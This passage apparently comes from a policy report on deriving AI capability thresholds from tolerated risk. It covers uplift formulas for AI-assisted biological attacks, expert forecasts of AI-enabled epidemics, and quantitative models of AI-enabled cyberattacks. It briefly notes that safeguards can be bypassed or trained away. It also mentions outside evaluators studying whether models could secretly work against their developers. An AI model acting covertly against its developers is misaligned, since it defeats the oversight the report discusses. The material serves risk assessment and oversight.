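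The food limit also covers a lifetime. Spread over 70 years, one in a million is about 1.4 in 100 million a year, so a yearly limit of one in a million allows 70 times as much risk. A developer that adopted "one in a million" because other industries use it would have to say whether it meant a yearly or a lifetime limit.

Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-11, a factor of 100,000. The two extremes were the British limit for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Some regulators are also deliberately stricter about larger accidents. For a nuclear accident in the Netherlands, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, so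 the permitted number of expected deaths falls tenfold.

### A worked example

The following example derives the highest uplift that a developer could accept from an AI model that helps people carry out a biological attack. All its inputs are invented. In the formula, *N* is the number of attempts a year, *s* is the share of attackers who would use the model, *p* is their chance of success without it, and *U* is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. For rare events, the yearly probability that the model adds is approximately:

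added yearly probability = *N* × *s* × *p* × (*U* − 1)

If *T* is the highest added probability that society tolerates, then:

highest tolerable *U* = 1 + *T* / (*N* × *s* × *p*)

Suppose society tolerates 100 expected deaths a year from such attacks, and each successful attack would kill 100,000 people. *T* is then 100 divided by 100,000, or 0.001 additional attacks a year, which is one every 1,000 years. Suppose also that ten groups attempt an attack each year and half of them would use the model. If an unaided group's probability of success, *p*, is 0.0005, the highest tolerable uplift is 1.4. If *p* is 0.00005, the highest tolerable uplift rises to 5.

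The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the risk that a limit implies. A developer that adopts a fivefold limit accepts an added probability of *N* × *s* × *p* × 4, whether or not it has calculated that figure. The last column of the table gives the resulting expected deaths.

| Chance of success without AI | Highest tolerable uplift, for 100 expected deaths a year | Expected deaths a year that a fivefold limit allows |
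|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 1.04 | 10,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 in 1 million | 41 | 10 |

At this tolerance, a fivefold limit is right only if unaided attackers succeed 5 times in 100,000. Anthropic has not published the inputs behind its own fivefold limit, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table that limit belongs to.

*U* is a ratio of success probabilities, not of rubric scores like those in Anthropic's trial. The unaided chance of success is too low to measure directly. If it is 5 in 100,000, researchers would have to observe 20,000 unaided attempts to expect one success.

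The formula assumes that the model does not lead anyone new to make an attempt. In the case where the highest tolerable uplift was 5, it would fall to 2.5 if the model led to five more attempts a year, all made with its help.

The tolerance in the example is also very generous by the standards of other industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people in the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators consider a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, which is a limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year. For an attack that kills 100,000 people, the same limit gives a *T* of one in a million, and the highest tolerable uplift falls from 5 to 1.004. No trial could detect an uplift that small. To justify a fivefold limit at this tolerance, a developer would have to believe that the attackers who would use its model would succeed only once in four million years without it.

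The comparison is inexact because the British limit covers one activity in one country, while an AI model may be available worldwide. But anyone who defends a fivefold limit must believe that attacks are extremely unlikely to succeed without AI, or that society should accept more risk from AI than from lorries carrying chemicals.

### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

The worked example includes no safeguards. In practice, a developer can release a more capable model if it also makes the model harder to misuse, so a capability threshold makes sense only for a given level of protection.

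Campos and colleagues' method pairs each threshold for danger with a threshold for safeguards. *Key risk indicators*, such as test scores, measure danger, and *key control indicators* measure whether safeguards are working. The developer chooses any two of three values (the tolerated risk, the level of danger and the level of protection), and the risk model determines the third. If the developer can't reach the required protection, it must pause development until it can.

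The case in which the limit was 1.4 shows how this works. Suppose that safeguards stop some of the attackers who would otherwise have got help from the model, and that those attackers do no better than they would have done without it. The share that the safeguards have to stop is 1 − *T* / (*N* × *s* × *p* × (*U* − 1)):

| Uplift without safeguards | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
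| 1.4 | None |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 11 | 96% |

With these invented figures, a fivefold uplift is acceptable if safeguards stop nine out of ten attackers, but not if they stop only eight.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must protect it against theft to a stated level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They acknowledge that current methods make it hard to link a score and a security level to a level of risk in this way. To choose the test, they would ask a panel of experts what a model would have to be able to do to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points, then use the tasks the experts named as the benchmark. Most existing benchmarks were built by choosing the tasks first and leaving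 the meaning of a high score for later.

Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerated risk as a budget that a developer divides among different dangers. The division matters as much as it does in aviation. If the 100 expected deaths in the worked example had to cover four equally dangerous scenarios, each would get 25, and the limit of 5 would fall to 2. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but an operator could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas.

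Neither paper settles how to divide the tolerated risk among companies. If society tolerates 100 expected deaths a year from AI as a whole and five companies each set their limit at 100, the total could reach 500 even if they all stay within their limits.

### Margins of safety

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should set some thresholds for intolerable risk without counting safeguards, because users can easily get round virtually all current safeguards or remove them by further training. In the example above, the limit would stay at 1.4 however good the developer believed its filters to be.

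This was a judgement about the safeguards of early 2025. It is most convincing for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor them or take them back. For a model that people can use only through the developer's service, ignoring safeguards would mean treating a well-protected model and an unprotected one as equally dangerous.

Raman and colleagues would also leave a margin between the threshold and the intolerable level of risk. They would put the threshold where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, so that the developer has to act before the increase becomes severe. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a threshold halfway to a human expert's ability, while developers of other models might use the expert's full level. They don't want the threshold so low that any detectable effect crosses it, because developers would then have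 a reason to avoid running sensitive tests. They give a 10% improvement in a single quality, such as accuracy, as an example of an effect that is detectable but not significant.

The report recommends multiplying likelihood by impact to find which risks are intolerable, as Koessler and colleagues do. But its own thresholds don't come from such a calculation. In biology and chemistry, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. Where the report gives examples of more precise limits, it uses "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers. Raman and colleagues say they are aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and setting one halfway to an expert is a reasonable precaution. But a developer would need an estimate of risk to know whether halfway was too cautious or not cautious enough.

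### What experts think

In autumn 2024, researchers from GovAI, Oxford and the OECD asked 379 experts how thresholds should be set. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of them, who rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
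| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Uplift studies should guide capability thresholds | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

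The experts strongly agreed that thresholds need a justification, but they didn't agree on what it should be. Their support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds was only moderate, and people in the private sector slightly opposed it on average (−0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else). Companies may know better than outsiders how unreliable the estimates are, and they would also be bound by the result.

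The experts were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk. The survey is limited as evidence, partly because it tested several proposals from the paper by Koessler and colleagues, which Schuett co-wrote. It also didn't ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and the researchers warn that this may have made thresholds look more desirable than the experts thought they were.

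### Who sets the tolerance

The people who would bear the risk have a stronger claim than the company that would profit to decide how many expected deaths to accept. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally define risk thresholds, and that companies should do so if regulators don't. Campos and colleagues agree, and point out that US airlines and aircraft makers don't set their own acceptable rate of catastrophic failures. Until a regulator acts, they want developers to publish their own risk tolerance, consult the public, and justify any departure from the norms of other industries.

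The experts in the survey strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Raman and colleagues add that the tolerable level of risk may differ between countries, since damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. A regulator in California or Brussels that sets a tolerance for a model used worldwide also sets it for people who can't vote there.

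*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from SaferAI, argues that companies already set a risk tolerance whenever they choose a capability threshold. The post describes a recurring argument in which one person objects that a model with the planned safeguards could lead to more than a million deaths, and another replies that the chance is only about 5%, which is acceptable. That is at least 50,000 expected deaths, a number that comes up only because someone objected. If a company publishes a capability threshold without its reasoning, critics have nothing specific to dispute.

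Even if a company didn't set the tolerance, it could still influence the result, because it would probably estimate the other inputs. In the worked example, a company could raise its limit from 1.4 to 5 without changing the tolerance, by claiming that unaided attackers are a tenth as likely to succeed as the example assumes. The experts considered it a serious problem that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to give each stage of an attack to a different assessor. An assessor who estimates only how much a model helps with acquiring materials can't easily steer the final figure towards the one the company wants.

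### Whether to count the benefits

People accept risks from aircraft and power stations because they want to travel and have electricity. Koessler and colleagues argue that the benefits of AI should likewise count when deciding how much risk from it is acceptable, and that larger benefits justify a higher limit. They separate setting the limit from a company's later decision about whether a particular model meets it. Regulators often say that no benefit can excuse a risk above the limit, which is consistent with that view if they already considered the benefits when they set it.

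Raman and colleagues are stricter. They think no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid an intolerable risk, though they accept weighing benefits against lesser risks. Both sides would still refuse to let a company justify exceeding a limit by citing its model's usefulness, but they disagree about how the limit should be set. If benefits counted for nothing in setting it, it would be hard to explain why society should tolerate even one expected death, and the highest tolerable uplift would be 1.

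Counting benefits changes the result substantially. In the worked example where the limit was 5, suppose the developer also expects its model to save 300 lives a year through medical research, and a regulator lets it offset deaths with lives saved. The tolerated death toll rises from 100 to 400, and the highest tolerable uplift rises from 5 to 17. The estimate of 300 lives would be at least as uncertain as the estimate of the risk, and the developer would have a strong incentive to overestimate it.

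Maritime regulators have tried to reduce this uncertainty by measuring benefits in money. They used company revenues to calculate how much economic benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. The method would also let the companies with the most sales take the most risk.

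A benefit should count towards a higher limit only if society would lose it under the stricter one. If a developer could block help with dangerous biology and still offer nearly all the medical research, most of the 300 lives would be saved either way and would not justify a higher limit. Many regulators apply a similar test to the cost of safeguards. When a risk falls between a level that is never acceptable and one that needs no further action, they require companies to keep reducing it until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The experts in the survey supported this rule for AI (0.90). It requires a company to show what a safeguard would cost before refusing to add it, though critics in other industries call the rule vague and say it discourages innovation.

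## Estimating risk from capability test results

A developer can also start from a test result and estimate how much the capability it measures raises the probability of harm. People can use this estimate to judge whether a proposed threshold would allow too much risk, though they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Because catastrophic attacks are rare, researchers use *expert elicitation*, which means collecting numerical estimates from specialists under rules meant to limit bias. Some researchers ask directly for the probability of a catastrophe. Others split an attack into steps, ask about each one and combine the answers.

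### Forecasts of an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

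The table gives the median expert's forecasts. The last column multiplies the increase in probability by 100,000 deaths.

| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% | At least 1,200 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | At least 950 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | At least 100 |

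These death tolls are minimums because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to be counted. If such epidemics killed a million people on average, the VCT result would imply 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

The experts thought that safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but AI developers control only some of those safeguards. The forecast assumes that developers prevent users from bypassing a model's refusals and that the law requires companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A capability threshold that is safe in a country with such a law may be too high in one without it.

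The VCT forecast is higher than the influenza forecast, which is odd because a good score on a written test is much weaker evidence of danger than half of non-experts being able to make a live virus. The experts may have reasoned that a model with top virologists' knowledge would also help skilled attackers, or the difference may be noise. Either way, a developer shouldn't rely on small differences between these medians.

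Anthropic's fivefold limit did not come from the forecast rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, although that rise is also fivefold. Anthropic published the limit in early 2025, before Williams and colleagues' study came out that July. The limit also applies to people's performance with a model, whereas the forecast is for the total risk of an epidemic.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

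### From a laboratory trial to a threshold

If the experts' forecast was right, the yearly risk should have been close to 1.5% once AI passed the VCT condition, unless safeguards had improved. But a later survey by the institute, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again produced a median of 0.3%. It covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The new panel may have had more faith in safeguards or not known about the VCT result. Or people may overestimate the effect of a capability when a survey asks them to imagine it.

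The panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher. The event was slightly broader than in the first study because it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

Parry and colleagues asked their study participants about a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in 2026, in which novices tried to complete three core tasks. They then told the study participants the trial's results and asked what a repeat with newer models would imply for the risk of an outbreak.

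| Novices who complete the core tasks with AI | Median forecast of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the 25% case, 5% of novices without AI succeeded, so the uplift was fivefold, but the forecast risk little more than doubled. One reason could be that the forecast includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which don't depend on how much AI helps novices.

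These answers are enough to derive a threshold for a trial. Between the first two rows, success rises by 20 percentage points and the yearly risk by 0.4 points, which adds at least 400 expected deaths, or at least 20 for each percentage point of success. If the tolerance is 100 expected deaths a year, as in the earlier example, the limit would be a success rate of 10%, twice the rate without AI. A limit of five times the rate without AI would allow four times as much harm.

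The limit depends heavily on how many people an outbreak would kill. If the average were a million, each percentage point would add 200 expected deaths and the limit would be 5.5%. A trial of ordinary size could not distinguish that from the unaided rate.

### A calculation for lone attackers

A survey that asks only for the final probability doesn't show what participants assumed about the number of attackers or their chances of success. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) states his assumptions about each for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

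Righetti defines a capability threshold with two parts. In a randomised trial, AI must enable an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise influenza. A panel of experts must also judge that AI helps to produce satisfactory plans for an attack. He then estimates how many people could make a virus and how likely each of them is to try:

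| Group | People | Share able to make a virus, without and with AI | Yearly chance that an able person tries, without and with AI | Expected attempts a year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3 in a million, unchanged | 0.009, 0.018 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03 in a million, 0.06 in a million | 0.006, 0.132 |
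| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01 in a million, 0.02 in a million | 0.002, 0.040 |

The last column is the product of Righetti's central estimates. His full model also allows for the authorities catching or stopping some attackers, and gives each remaining attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. In his simulations, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

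Graduates account for about a third of the attempts without AI and 70% with it. The result therefore depends heavily on the probability that a graduate who could make a virus would try, and nobody can measure a probability of a few in 100 million. If AI made graduates more able to attack but no more likely to try, the estimate of total attempts with AI would be about a third lower.

Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median for expected deaths with AI was 8,000, with an interval from 550 to 250,000. A developer that could tolerate 10,000 expected deaths a year couldn't tell from either interval whether a model at this threshold was acceptable.

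Righetti concludes that a model past the threshold would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he takes as $100 billion. But OpenAI's figure describes the size of an event, so an epidemic that killed millions would exceed it no matter how unlikely the epidemic was. Righetti compares the figure with expected yearly damage, which in effect turns the minimum harm that counts as severe into a risk threshold. OpenAI hasn't said that it would accept anything close to $100 billion of expected damage a year.

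Righetti chose the 10% figure, a round number, before calculating the risk. It has the practical advantage that a trial could detect it. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%. Hong and colleagues' trial was almost that large.

A stricter tolerance would be much harder to test. If added deaths were proportional to the increase in the share of graduates who succeed, a limit of 100 expected deaths a year would allow that share to rise by only 0.08 percentage points. Researchers would need more than 200,000 people in each group to detect such a small rise. A developer with this tolerance would have to rely on safeguards instead of trying to show that its model gives too little help to matter.

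Righetti has published the model as an online calculator, so critics can replace his assumptions with their own. If a developer adopted the threshold and stated how much risk it would accept, the threshold would nearly qualify for the grade "derivation published".

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen often enough to leave better records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by SaferAI, modelled nine kinds, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

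expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did, and the model multiplies these chances.

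They first estimate every factor assuming that AI gives attackers no significant help. They then estimate AI's effect using scores on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, which they rank by how quickly the fastest human team solved them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. For each factor, the experts consider the hardest task an AI model can complete on one of the benchmarks, then estimate what attackers could do with that model.

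Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. This took so long that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

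Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into a distribution of losses. In each run, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times shows how often the loss is small, large or extreme. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert preserves the effect of an expert who is pessimistic about everything.

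In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase, because AI already helps with writing personalised emails and collecting information about targets. A model able to complete every benchmark task raised risk further. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario.

The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's answers suggested that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from how the method handles ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution with this average:

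average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Murray and colleagues found that Claude often narrowed lopsided ranges, which can lower the estimated risk even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if the most likely number of attackers is 10, in a range from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If Claude thinks AI changes nothing but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average drops to 10 and the estimated risk falls by about a quarter.

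They don't recommend basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as working out which kinds of attack defenders should prepare for first.

### From a benchmark score to a ransomware loss

The ransomware scenario concerns skilled groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They estimate that about 200 of these are skilled groups of about ten people and that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size. Of the groups that do, 40% both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

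Each group would have enough staff time for about 150 attempts a year, while records of past attacks suggest 350. Murray and colleagues settle on 200 per group, or about 2,000 a year in total.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench benchmark, and an OpenAI coding agent completed 12.5% of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues then matched each score to a task in their difficulty ranking, and the experts estimated the factors for attackers with a model that could complete tasks up to that difficulty. The example below shows how the estimates combine. Only the first two figures without AI come from the study, and the others are invented.

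| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 240 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $173 million |

Each of the four factors rises by at most 60%, but the loss more than triples. A test of whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would measure only one of these increases.

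A developer could use such a model to derive a benchmark cut-off. The experts made estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty on each benchmark, so the developer could find the task at which the expected loss passes its limit. But the cut-off would depend on who made the estimates. In this scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Claude also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI model that could do a harder task, so its estimated risk could pass the limit at one task and drop below it at the next.

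### Computer worms and everyday crime

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* starts from a capability, as Righetti does. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. In a 2025 pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters considered a world in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

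GovAI concludes that AI companies should test for this capability. An event that caused $10 billion in damage would be ten times California's harm floor but far below the floor of hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. So a company that considered only events above OpenAI's floor could miss most of the damage in this forecast.

Ordinary cybercrime is even easier to miss. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that safety frameworks usually focus on single large events, while cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents. Phishing had the largest proportional increase in SaferAI's models, but one successful phishing email is very unlikely to cost $1 billion. A threshold based on expected yearly loss would count the combined harm from many such attacks.

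### Reliability of the estimates

Nobody can check the epidemic forecasts against events soon enough to be useful, because AI models change greatly within months. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years would be 86% if the yearly risk were 1.5% and 97% if it were 0.3%, so even a decade without one would barely help distinguish between these risks. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions even with similar risk models.

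Forecasters can be tested on nearer questions, and they have made mistakes in both directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on the VCT. But when Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the laboratory trial, they expected AI to help much more than it did:

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
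| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Underestimating test scores and overestimating practical help are different mistakes, and correcting one doesn't correct the other. Together, these mistakes suggest that it is especially hard to judge how a score relates to real-world uplift. The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the result, so expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it.

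After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasts also became much closer together. Some of this convergence may reflect learning from the trial, but participants had also seen one another's forecasts, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

Estimates from small panels are sensitive to individual mistakes. One of the nine experts in SaferAI's study gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. In the simulation based on the human estimates, a few extreme values pulled the average loss above the middle half of the results. A developer that used the average would get a much stricter threshold than one that used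 the median.

Righetti's results broadly agree with the institute's survey, but this is weak confirmation because he co-wrote the survey and used forecasts as evidence for his own estimates. SaferAI's simulated experts aren't independent of one another either, since all five are the same AI model.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. SaferAI's "state of the art" was the best AI of October 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI's Astra could break into a well-defended browser. The GovAI survey on worms took place before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. A scenario can also change when defenders respond, but Murray and colleagues didn't model new defences. They assumed that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, because determined people could still get round most safeguards.

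*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) questioned the threat models themselves, arguing that the scientific evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. Models have since done much better on tests of virology knowledge, which weakens that conclusion, but the laboratory trial supports the paper's warning against inferring practical danger from limited tests.

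### The modellers' replies

Murray and colleagues answer that publishing numbers helps experts find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have very different probabilities in mind, and the number of attackers may be the only thing they disagree about. Murray and colleagues also point out that nuclear engineers use expert judgement where data are missing, and that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods. These are good reasons to publish rough estimates and improve them, but not to base a legal limit on the current ones.

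A critic in an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method, guessed that asking experts directly for the final estimate would work better than building a model from benchmark scores. Experts may know things about an AI system that its scores don't show. The modellers conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and that some experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they had to estimate. They plan to add evidence from realistic simulated networks, records of how models behave and incident reports.

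Asking experts to estimate the risk directly avoids multiplying many uncertain numbers and lets them use everything they know. Breaking the estimate into steps lets a developer replace a guess with a measurement when one becomes available, which matters more for a threshold that the developer has to defend and update. If different people carry out the two methods, the results can be used to check each other.

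Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, interprets its survey more modestly in an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh, saying that AI capabilities expected soon "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic". The survey supports this claim better than it supports the figure of 1.5%.

### Inputs that researchers could measure

Researchers could replace some of the guesses in these models with data:

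| Input | Possible measurement | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success in the laboratory | Repeated trials with and without AI | Whether success with harmless materials carries over to a weapon |
| Success at each step of a cyberattack | Tests on realistic simulated networks | How real defenders would respond |
| Number of cybercriminals and attacks | Records from police, insurers and security companies | Attacks that nobody detects or reports |
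| Share of attackers whom safeguards stop | Attempts by testers to get round them | Methods that nobody has yet tried |
| Share of dangerous DNA orders that suppliers block | Test orders | How well attackers could disguise an order |
| People who would attempt a biological attack | No good direct measurement | Almost all of it |

Murray and colleagues would ideally use controlled trials that compare attacks with and without AI, but these are expensive and sometimes impossible to run realistically, as with state espionage. Trials also measure only existing AI models, while a benchmark-based estimate can cover models that don't exist yet.

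Participants in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the laboratory trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. A 2026 result far above 7% would mean that the participants had underestimated AI's practical help this time, and that a threshold based on their forecasts needed revising.

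## The case for thresholds that are not derived

Attempts to derive thresholds from risk produce very wide ranges. In the worked example with a tolerance of 100 expected deaths a year, the highest tolerable uplift ranged from 1.04 to 41, depending on a success rate that nobody can measure. A developer that waited for better estimates would release several models in the meantime. It could instead pick a number by judgement and act on it, as road authorities do with speed limits. An engineer might argue for 27 or 34 miles an hour on a particular street, but drivers and police can work with 30.

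A fixed number could make a developer act before the evidence is complete and resist pressure to release a model. It could also avoid false precision and let outsiders check what the developer did. Developers have now had enough models near their thresholds to test these claims.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Compute thresholds do the most to prompt early action because, as a first filter, they can identify a model for examination before anyone knows what it can do.

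In the two clearest cases of early action on test results, the developer acted without the model crossing a numerical threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 although the model scored below the 2.8 limit, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra under a definition that contains no figures. Help Net Security reported that by the time OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, it had begun to isolate Astra's test environments, limit the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthen the encryption of its weights. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

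Both companies acted because they treated uncertainty as a reason for protection. A developer can do this as easily with a threshold stated in words as with a numerical one, but a number makes it easier to explain how close a result is to the threshold. Anthropic could point out that 2.53 was near 2.8, while OpenAI had no such way to tell outsiders in August how near Astra was to Critical.

### Holding firm under pressure

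A company that wants to release a model before its competitors has a reason to conclude that the model is safe enough. A number chosen months earlier should be harder for the company to reinterpret than a word like "significantly".

Developers that set their own thresholds can also decide when those thresholds don't apply, and they have a poor record of keeping to them. Anthropic released two models with baseline safeguards although they had passed its cut-off on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it did not treat its rule-in limit for Opus 4 as decisive. xAI argued that its dishonesty results mattered less for a coding model. Some of these decisions were sensible, since the virology test was a weak guide to practical danger.

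Thresholds set in law have been more stable. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 operations in April 2026, although researchers had recommended raising it, and a developer that exceeds it has to argue for an exemption. This threshold was not derived either. It has probably stayed the same because the companies it covers can't change it.

### Checking from outside

Ho and Berg could calculate that the fivefold limit required a score of 125% because Anthropic had published the limit and the control group's score. Nobody could find that kind of mistake in a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance". However, outsiders also need the result to check whether a model meets a limit, and xAI never said whether its coding model met the 1-in-20 limit on restricted questions.

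Developers have started to let outside specialists examine their work directly. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.

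Evaluators with this access can find problems that no threshold covers. But the public has to trust their judgement, whereas anyone can compare 2.53 with 2.8. The access may also be narrower than promised. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### False precision

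A derived limit of 1.4 would imply more accuracy than its inputs could support. It is more honest for a developer to use a round number and say that it chose the number by judgement. Anthropic's 2.8, by contrast, looks like the result of a calculation that readers can't inspect.

But a developer can derive a threshold without false precision by publishing the whole range of estimates and explaining why it chose a particular point within it. The developer would still be using judgement, but critics would know how much of the choice rested on evidence.

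### What critics can't do with a bare number

If Anthropic said that it chose a fivefold limit because unaided attackers succeed 5 times in 100,000, a biologist could dispute that rate. If it gives no reason, the biologist can only say that the limit seems too high or too low.

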